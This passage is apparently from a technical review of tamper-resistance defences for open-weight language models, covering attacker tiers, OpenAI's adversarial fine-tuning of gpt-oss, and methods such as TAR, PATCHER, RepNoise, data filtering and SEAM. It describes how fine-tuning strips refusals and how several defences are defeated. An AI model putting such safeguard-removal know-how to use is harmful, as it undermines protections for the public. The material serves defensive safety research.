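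For accidents, the minimum over all attacks is arguably the wrong measure. A hospital uses a common learning rate and harmless data, and stops when the notes are good enough, rather than searching for the setting that removes refusals fastest. A better test would measure how often this kind of ordinary fine-tuning damages the safeguards. A defence that fails only at unusual settings could do well on this test and still be useless against an attacker. The defence would also have to let the hospital finish its training. Spectral deformation in its present form does not allow this, though Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that future versions might block training only on some kinds of data.

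In the security regime, the effect of a cost depends on the attacker's resources. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM series of open-weight models, describe four levels of attacker in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

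At today's levels of resistance, the cost of the extra steps would matter little to anyone who trains models. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, or very roughly a cent a step. At that price, TAR's 56 extra steps would cost less than a dollar. A skilled developer who copied a low learning rate from a tutorial might fail against TAR and give up, but one who tried a higher rate would succeed. Ordinary users do not train models, so a longer attack does not directly affect them.

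A much larger cost might deter hobbyists and small groups. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think that even requiring a substantial training budget would stop only attackers with little skill or money, and would not prevent a state from removing safeguards to develop weapons. The attacker in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss could spend millions of dollars on computing. At a cent a step, one million dollars would buy 100 million steps, although steps on a model as large as gpt-oss-120b cost more.

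A model's size is itself a barrier to attackers. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is limited mainly to well-resourced actors. This barrier tends to fall over time. Henderson and colleagues described how compression and more efficient fine-tuning had already made it possible to adapt very large models on ordinary hardware, and how one open-source project ran a Llama model with several billion parameters on a laptop.

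### What a step count leaves out

Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as measures of an attack, and the field has not settled on one. Steps are easy to count, but some need more memory and time than others. One way to defeat spectral deformation is to add layers to the model until ordinary training works again. In an experiment on a small model, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that this increased the memory needed from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time for each step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Even with the same number of steps, an attacker would have to pay for a larger machine and wait almost three times as long.

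Data can be a bigger obstacle than computation, depending on what the attacker wants. It is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals, which takes only a few examples. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research showing that an attacker can get the safety-trained model to write them. Data matters more when the attacker wants to teach the model new skills. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that datasets for some harms, such as fraud, are difficult to find. OpenAI observed that assembling some of the biology data for its tests took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier data is. The relearning experiments above do not help answer this, because the researchers gave the attacker a thousand questions with answers from the benchmark they used for testing.

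A step count also usually covers only the successful run. An attacker who did not know the best learning rate for TAR might start with the lowest in the table, waste 510 steps, and then succeed at the next rate after 126 more, for a total of 636. Running all five rates in parallel and stopping at the first success would take about 330 steps in total. The undefended model would need about 50 by the same method, so TAR would still require 6.6 times as many. Henderson and colleagues account for this search by listing the number of settings tried as a possible unit for C. However, an attacker who finds a good setting can publish it so that others don't have to repeat the search.

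Skill is the hardest requirement of an attack to quantify. Rescaling queries and keys takes almost no computation, but the attacker has to know the method and apply it correctly. Once a paper has described the method and someone has written a program for it, attackers need little skill to use it. A count of training steps made before the method was known would not reflect any of this.

### Shared copies and other models

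The cost of an attack matters less because one person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which others can then download without repeating the attack. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider this interaction between strong and weak attackers more important than any one level of attacker. Making an attack too costly for ordinary users would therefore protect the public only if everyone who could still afford it either chose not to carry it out or kept the result private.

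A state or criminal group that had spent heavily on an attack might keep the modified model to itself. But people already share models whose refusals have been removed, and thousands are in circulation. If a thousand people use a model that cost $10,000 to modify, the attack has cost $10 per user.

Attackers can also choose a different model. Henderson and colleagues note that when access to one model is restricted, malicious actors can turn to an equally capable model that is openly available. The same applies to tamper resistance. Attacking the TAR model takes 66 steps, but an attacker can instead download the undefended Llama and attack it in 10. The effort an attacker needs is therefore that of the easiest of three options: attacking the defended model, attacking a comparable one, or training a new one.

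This suggests a change to Henderson and colleagues' formulas, which compare the released weights with random ones. That comparison made sense when few capable models were public, but today an attacker's best alternative is usually another open-weight model. Replacing the random weights θᵣ with the weights of the best alternative would measure how much the new release adds to what attackers already have, which risk assessors call marginal risk. On this measure, tamper resistance helps most when the protected model is clearly more capable than any undefended one, and it loses its value as undefended models catch up.

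One developer's caution can therefore achieve little by itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. Judging releases by marginal risk can also make each one look acceptable when the total risk is not. If every developer compares its model only with a competitor's latest, each increase in risk is small, but Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that these increases can add up to a large one over successive releases.

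### Testing the worst case before release

A hitting time measures the effort an attacker needs to reach a fixed level of harm. A developer can instead fix a generous budget and measure how much harm an attacker could achieve with it. OpenAI took this second approach with gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It simulated this attacker using its own internal training methods. It first put the model through a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests.

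For biology, the company then trained the model to use a web browser and trained it on public and internal datasets, including some made for the purpose. For example, it had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking exercises from competitions.

On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts on those questions, but it was still much worse than experts at debugging protocols. It beat the closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with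 web browsing.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to its decision to publish. It compared gpt-oss, fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, with rival open models as released. That probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the comparison cautious. The comparison with o3 depended on a separate judgement that o3 itself was below the level OpenAI defines as high risk.

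The safeguards failed almost completely, so these results were not evidence of tamper resistance. OpenAI published the model because it judged that a version without safeguards would not be capable enough to cause much additional harm. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. A developer whose model failed the worst-case test would have to withhold it or show that its safeguards could withstand an attack, and then the hitting time would matter a great deal.

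Developers rarely publish such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's were the only ones they knew of for a frontier open-weight model. They worry that without common standards for these tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. Other kinds of safety reporting are uneven too. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

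Concordia AI and Z.AI now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend releasing models in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then gave wider access through its servers. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If a developer learns before publishing the weights that an attack takes less effort than expected, it can still keep them private.

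## Training a model to withstand fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training lowers a loss at the weights the developer releases, θ. An attacker who fine-tunes the model changes these weights to θ′, where the loss may be high again. In many defences meant to withstand fine-tuning, the developer therefore estimates the θ′ an attack would produce, measures how safe the model would be with those weights, and adjusts θ to make the attacked model safer.

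This resembles adversarial training, an older way of making image classifiers harder to fool. The defender looks for a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it, then trains the classifier on the changed image. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

The defender cannot know the real attack, so each method needs a substitute for it. MLAC and TAR use a short harmful fine-tuning run, while Vaccine and VAA search for the most damaging change of a limited size. RepNoise and pretraining data filtering instead try to remove the harmful information that an attacker would build on.

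### MLAC: making a task hard to learn

Henderson and colleagues developed MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring) for their paper on self-destructing models. Meta-learning means training a model to respond to later training in a particular way. Researchers usually use it to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. MLAC uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a harmful task is hard to learn.

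The biography experiment trained a very small model, BERT-tiny, to identify people's professions but not their gender. In each round of training, an inner loop simulated an attack and an outer loop updated the defence.

The inner loop took a copy of the model and trained it for K steps to identify gender, which produced a series of attacked weights, θ₁ to θ_K. The outer loop measured how each of these did on other biographies and then changed the original weights:

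θ ← θ − η∇[ℓ_profession(θ) − average of ℓ_gender(θ₁), …, ℓ_gender(θ_K)]

Because of the minus sign before the average, this step lowers the loss on professions and raises the attacked copies' loss on gender. The outer loop also tuned the simulated attacker's learning rate and the final layer it used to identify gender, so the defence faced a stronger attack as training went on. Henderson and colleagues ran 50,000 of these rounds.

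On a task with only two answers, such as predicting gender, a model trained to have a high loss could give the wrong answer every time, and an attacker could then get the right answers by swapping them. The researchers therefore applied the best available linear correction to the attacked model's outputs before measuring its loss, so that the defence gained nothing by reversing the answers. The correction improved the results modestly.

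The inner loop mattered much more. With no inner steps and no correction, MLAC is the same as an earlier method, adversarial censoring, which removes information about gender from the model as it stands. That method had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. With 16 inner steps, the attacked model's performance on gender stayed close to that of a model with random weights, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps, about 60 times as long as the simulation. This result is for one task on a tiny model.

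The defended model also learned to identify professions from a few examples better than an ordinary BERT-tiny did. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours MLAC, because the model's training had included professions throughout. They did not establish whether it could still learn harmless tasks that its training had not included.

### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a safeguard that does not itself need to resist tampering. They train the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text points towards random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token, while they preserve its performance on ordinary text. They then repeat the following round 750 times:

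1. Choose a simulated attack at random and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the model.
2. Measure the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, at the attacked weights, on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Measure the retain loss, L_retain, at the unattacked weights, on harmless text.
4. Update the unattacked weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

Over all the rounds, TAR tries to find the θ that minimises

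λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs set how much each loss counts. For biosecurity, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. The retain loss is the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on any drift in the model's internal activity on harmless text, compared with its activity just after the initial safeguard.

The biosecurity version was trained against six simulated attacks, which combined two learning rates with three choices of data. One of the data choices switched from harmless to hazardous text at a random point in the run.

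The update in step 4 is the hard part to compute. L_TR depends on θ through all 64 steps of the attack, and an exact gradient would have to trace that dependence back to the start. If the attack had only one step, θ′ = θ − η∇L_attack(θ), the exact gradient would be

(I − ηH) ∇L_TR(θ′)

I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss, which for this model has 8 billion rows and columns. A 64-step attack would add a factor like this for every step. TAR drops the ηH and uses only ∇L_TR(θ′), a first-order approximation because it needs only first derivatives. The defender works out which change would make the attacked model safer and makes that change to the unattacked one. The approximation ignores how changing θ also changes the path the attack will take.

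TAR also saves computation by measuring L_TR at regular points during each simulated attack, since a 64-step run passes through the weights that a 4-step or 8-step attack would have reached. Even with these savings, Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC works by raising the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low for the rest, so it would have delayed a real attacker by only those few steps. Raising this loss can also make training diverge, because the loss has no upper limit.

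They chose to maximise entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.8.

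A model that gives almost all its probability to one wrong token has high loss but low entropy, and a few training steps may be enough to move that probability to the right token. At maximum entropy, every token has probability 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the attacker's loss is log V on any text. The upper limit on entropy probably helps too, because a defence cannot make up for low entropy late in the attack with an enormous value at the beginning. It has to raise entropy throughout the attack.

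By the end of TAR's training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attack. In a real attack of 1,000 steps, entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model treated with LLMU, an unlearning method, needed fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the range where hazardous knowledge returns.

TAR trains refusal with the loss from direct preference optimization rather than a maximum-entropy loss, because a model that gives every token the same probability cannot write a refusal. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the defender then adjusts θ so that the attacked model still gives refusals a higher probability than harmful answers.

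### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version with 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and repeated each one three times. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions and on MMLU, excluding the MMLU subjects closest to those questions. It includes versions of TAR with a part missing or a lower λ_TR.

| Model | General accuracy before attack | Biosecurity accuracy before attack | Average biosecurity accuracy after attack |
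|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU (an unlearning method) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR's initial safeguard alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR without the initial safeguard | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR with λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The unlearning methods and TAR's initial safeguard all brought accuracy close to 25%, the score from guessing, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. Adding the simulated attacks to the initial safeguard lowered accuracy after a real attack from 61.6% to 35.2%. TAR also did well in chemical security (27.1% after attack, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model) and cybersecurity (28.6%, compared with 46.4%).

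The training caused a large loss of general ability. Before any attack, the full version scored 12.6 percentage points below the undefended model on general questions. Much of that loss came from the last increase in λ_TR, from 1 to 4, which lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points and biosecurity accuracy after attack by another 4.7.

The results also depended on which attacks the defender had simulated. TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. An earlier version failed against attacks that combined separate stages of harmless and hazardous training, which brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations reduced accuracy after the 500-step attacks to 29.7%.

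When the researchers lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to as many as 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer with each increase. They had to correct their first results because a software error had made the test attacks present examples in orders already used in training. After the correction, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000, depending on the order of the data. Independent tests later broke TAR in several other ways.

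When TAR prevented the attacker from recovering hazardous knowledge, the attacked model's general accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for preserving general ability, but they acknowledge the risk to honest users whose fine-tuning data contains some hazardous text.

Ordinary fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity version's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its accuracy on biosecurity questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The learning rate was a tenth of the lowest one in the simulated biosecurity attacks, so this result does not show that people could fine-tune the model at more usual rates.

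TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks with a set of 541 harmful conversations, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts only slightly, to an average of 63.9% across five attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any fine-tuning attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, with attempts succeeding 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. It also scored 6.3 instead of 8.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

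### Other ways to simulate an attack

TAR must run a new 64-step attack for every update to the defence. Later methods change how the defender produces the attacked weights or what the defender measures on them.

Booster simulates a single harmful step. Zloczower and colleagues give the formula L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) for simulated attacks. In Booster, the penalty R is how much this step lowers the harmful loss. Training therefore favours weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress at first. Simulating one step gives little information about what happens several hundred steps later, when the model may have reached weights where progress is faster.

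*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork takes the model's internal activity on a harmful prompt and produces a patch, a set of LoRA matrices intended to make the model comply. Training alternates between the two networks, holding one fixed while updating the other. The hypernetwork learns to produce harmful patches, and the model learns to prefer safe answers even with a patch in place. A separate loss, computed without the patch, protects general ability.

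Producing a patch this way is much faster than fine-tuning, and the defender can compute an exact gradient through the hypernetwork instead of approximating it as TAR does. But the gradient is exact only for the hypernetwork's attacks, and someone with the weights can make changes that the hypernetwork never produced. For example, full fine-tuning is not restricted to LoRA's thin matrices.

PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces, makes the simulated attack longer and uses it many times. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, δ, is the attack vector. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender adds the same δ to the current weights and trains the model on safe answers both with and without it:

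α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

The researchers set α to 0.5 because the model sometimes became incoherent when α was 1. They repeated the cycle 15 times, which took 4,500 simulated attack steps and 15,000 defence updates in total. By comparison, TAR used 48,000 simulated steps for its 750 biosecurity updates.

The main test of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set, compared with 56.0% for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 simulated steps and more slowly after that.

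PATCHER's protection depends heavily on the attacker's data. The 18.2% rate is for harmful examples from BeaverTails, which the defender had also used. When the examples came from Toxic-DPO instead, the rate was 71.4%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

The researchers offer a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. They compare the gradient that the defender uses with the exact one and call the relative error σ. If the real attack has T_test steps and the simulated one has T_train, then for a small learning rate η

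σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses can change, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be compared with the defender's. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term in the brackets, so the result supports longer simulations. The first term comes from ignoring the second derivatives, so it remains even when the simulated and real attacks are equally long, and it grows with the length of the real attack. Once the bound passes 1, it no longer guarantees that an update helps, so the result gives no assurance against an attacker who keeps training. The result also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate.

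The AntiDote and PATCHER papers reach very different conclusions about the older methods. The AntiDote paper reports that Booster reduced a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's share of harmful answers from 44.2% to 13.5%, and that AntiDote reduced it to 9.8%. In the PATCHER tests on AdvBench, 57.4% of answers were harmful with Booster, which was no better than ordinary safety training, and 91.2% were harmful with TAR, which was far worse. Both attacks used data that was one-fifth harmful, but the models, training settings and judges of harmfulness differed. The PATCHER paper argues that earlier defences mostly targeted LoRA and similar methods, not full fine-tuning. Each paper also relied on its own implementations of rival methods, which may not have been the best possible ones.

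### Safety that survives small changes

Vaccine and VAA do not simulate a fine-tuning run. They look for the change of limited size that does most damage to the model's safety training, and train the model to stay safe despite it. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form as

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

Δ is the set of changes the defender prepares for, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. The defender looks for the θ that minimizes this objective. Ordinary training aims for a low loss at θ itself, while this kind of training also aims to keep the loss low at all the points around θ.

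In Vaccine, δ changes the model's internal activations. In VAA, it changes the weights, and training puts more emphasis on whichever group of safety examples the model is currently doing worst on. Neither the search for δ nor the final loss uses harmful answers, since L_align is computed on refusals and ordinary tasks. Both defences therefore depend less on a particular set of harmful examples than TAR and PATCHER do.

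Vaccine's weakness is that it limits the size of δ, and a long enough fine-tuning run can exceed that limit. A test in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) fits this explanation. The researchers attacked a Llama 2 chat model and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. After their weakest attack, with 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, the average score was 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 without it. After stronger attacks, the average was at least 0.70 with or without Vaccine. Increasing Vaccine's perturbation setting tenfold made almost no difference.

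That test may be harder than the situation Vaccine was designed for. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues note that Vaccine assumes the defender still controls the fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues include Vaccine in their review of open-weight defences because a developer can apply it before release.

### Scrambling harmful representations

RepNoise, the method that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues propose, tries to remove harmful information from the model instead of only suppressing it. Zloczower and colleagues give the general form of such defences as

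L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, so the minus sign means training raises it. R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. In RepNoise, this penalty is the distance between those activations and random noise, measured at each layer.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues derive the noise penalty from an approximate theory of training. In this theory, the chance that fine-tuning reaches harmful weights within a given time depends on how far the loss must fall and on the gradients along the way. They argue that this chance is lowest when the internal activations carry as little information as possible about the harmful text. The derivation relies on simplifications, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues have since disputed that removing this information guarantees resistance.

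The experiments suggest why raising the harmful loss is not enough by itself. Without the noise penalty, training mostly changed the last layers of the model, and harmfulness reached at least 0.64 in all but the weakest attack. With the penalty, the changes spread through the whole model. The defence gave no protection if the first ten or so layers were kept fixed while training it, whereas fixing most of the later layers made little difference.

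They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether a text was harmful. It was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. Harmful fine-tuning did not make it more accurate on either model, which suggests that the attack mainly uses information already in the model.

In the main test, the undefended Llama 2 model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 for harmfulness after six attacks, while the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy falling from 46% to 45%. The two models also did about equally well after fine-tuning on five tasks of turning structured data into sentences. On the paper's own evidence, RepNoise came closer than TAR to meeting all four conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*.

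RepNoise generalised poorly to other datasets. It resisted training on categories of harm left out of the defence, such as violence, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails. Harmful questions from another collection could break it, and a defence built on questions and answers did not protect against training on toxic text. Fine-tuning on one of the harmless tasks also seemed to weaken it slightly, since a later attack then raised harmfulness to 0.27. The researchers warn that an attacker who searches thoroughly for good settings can defeat RepNoise, and later tests confirmed this.

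### Leaving the information out

The Oxford result on filtered pretraining data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter first looks for terms from a list that another language model extracted from about 24,000 scientific documents on hazardous biology. If a document contains at least two of them, a small classifier determines whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the filter uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list caught, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data.

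A model can do well on WMDP without knowing the subject. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

The attacker fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on hazardous scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the processing of harmful text after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their models with TAR, which they considered too compute-intensive and delicate to train. They found that the filtered models lost no ability outside biology. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid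 circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

This is the longest that any of these methods has resisted an attack in its developers' own tests, but the result applies to one way of teaching the missing subject. The attacker trained the model on scientific papers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues instead used questions and answers from the benchmark, and found that filtering slowed the attack by a factor of only 1.2. Learning a field from its papers may take longer than learning the answers to a set of questions, though the two experiments also differed in their settings.

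Filtering also does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers note that a model provides less additional help in such cases, because a person who can find the document can also read it.

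They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly at best, and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false documents still taught the model some general biology, which improved its guesses.

### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Assumption about the attacker | General ability | Harmless fine-tuning |
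|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Uses data, learning rates and run lengths close enough to the simulated ones | Fell from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity version | Economics accuracy rose by 5 points at a low learning rate |
| PATCHER | Moves the weights in directions similar to the simulated attack vectors | Sometimes incoherent at the strongest setting | Accuracy in mathematics about the same as with ordinary safety training |
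| Vaccine | Changes internal activations by no more than the defender allowed for | Little evidence in these comparisons | Average accuracy of 65.6% on four tasks, against 66.2% with ordinary safety training, in tests by Sanyal and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Uses harmful examples similar to the defender's | MMLU fell from 46% to 45% | Matched the original model on five tasks |
| Data filtering | Cannot cheaply teach the missing subject or make up for it with documents in the prompt | No loss found outside biology | Did not restore the missing knowledge |

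The figures come from different models and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They show, however, that a model can sometimes be made resistant with less loss of general ability than TAR caused. RepNoise and data filtering reduced general ability only slightly by these measures, although both protected against a narrower range of attacks than their main results might suggest.

TAR, PATCHER, Vaccine and RepNoise start from an existing model, so a developer could apply them shortly before release. To filter the data, the developer has to decide before pretraining what the model should not know, and may have to train the model again if the filter has a mistake.

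All of these methods require the developer to define the harm in advance. Henderson and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which tasks to block and collect data on them, and that collecting this data is itself risky. Vaccine needs the least data, since refusals to harmful prompts are enough. RepNoise needs both a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt, which makes its data more expensive to collect.

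The tests of trainability leave out the users these defences are most likely to affect. They cover economics, mathematics and turning data into sentences, which are all far from the hazardous subjects. A laboratory adapting a model for vaccine research would train it on text much closer to what TAR treats as an attack, and might damage the model. With a filtered model, the laboratory would have to teach it much of the missing virology.

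## Models built to lose their abilities when attacked

As Zloczower and colleagues point out, an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. A collapse defence lets the attacker train the model to be harmful, but prepares the weights so that this training also destroys the model's general ability.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker safety goal than refusal. The model only has to avoid producing harmful answers, so one that can no longer follow any instruction meets the goal.

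An experiment in *CTRAP* suggests why a defender might target general ability. The researchers applied either RepNoise or an unlearning method called NPO to Llama 2 models, then fine-tuned them on 500 harmful examples. Both defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models' loss on harmful text was close to that of an undefended model. *CTRAP* attributes this to the models' general ability to learn, which an attacker can use to restore whatever the defender removed.

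### SEAM: making two gradients oppose each other

SEAM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, works on two gradients at the same weights. The first, g_a, comes from harmful questions with harmful answers, and the second, g_b, comes from ordinary questions and answers. The defender measures the angle between them by their cosine similarity:

L_sd(θ) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM's training pushes it towards −1.

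Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −3). Both gradients have length 5 and their product is −24, so the cosine similarity is −24/25, or −0.96. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4), which is (−0.03, −0.04). For a small step, multiplying each gradient by this movement gives the approximate change in each loss:

harmful loss: 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25

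ordinary loss: (−4) × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = +0.24

The model gets better at harmful answers and worse at everything else by almost the same amount. If g_b had been (4, −3), at right angles to g_a, the ordinary loss would not have changed. Training on ordinary data would instead move the weights by (0.04, 0.03), which lowers the ordinary loss by 0.25 and raises the harmful loss by 0.24. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore leave the model's abilities intact.

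The full SEAM loss has two more terms:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + αL_up(θ) + βL_sd(θ)

L_ul is the loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed, so training makes those answers less likely. The attacker then needs more training steps, and each extra step does more damage to the model. L_up is the loss on refusals to the same harmful prompts, and it keeps the released model safe and coherent. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability. When they reduced β to 0.0001, a fairly strong attack produced a model that was both harmful and capable.

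Lowering L_sd requires second derivatives, because the defender has to know how each gradient would change if the weights changed. TAR ignores these derivatives, but SEAM estimates them. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is a direction in the space of weights, then

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

The defender computes a gradient, shifts the weights slightly along v, computes the gradient again and divides the change in the gradient by the size of the shift. Wang and colleagues used a shift of 0.001. Much larger shifts made the estimate inaccurate, and much smaller ones caused numerical errors.

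### How SEAM performed

Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for 500 steps. They then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails that the defence had not used, for 250 steps at each of five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 100, for the model's answers, and general ability is average accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks.

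| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6% | 5.0 | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

Under the weaker attacks, the SEAM model stayed safe without collapsing. After training at a learning rate of 0.00005, it still wrote fluent refusals to questions about poisons and cracking games. At 0.0001, it answered the same questions with long strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you", and its score on four-choice questions testing general ability was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

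Training slowly for longer might get an attacker past a defence designed to withstand attacks, but here it made the model collapse. At a learning rate of 0.000001, harmfulness fell from 9.9 after 12,500 steps to zero after 50,000, while general ability fell from 39.2% to 25.7%.

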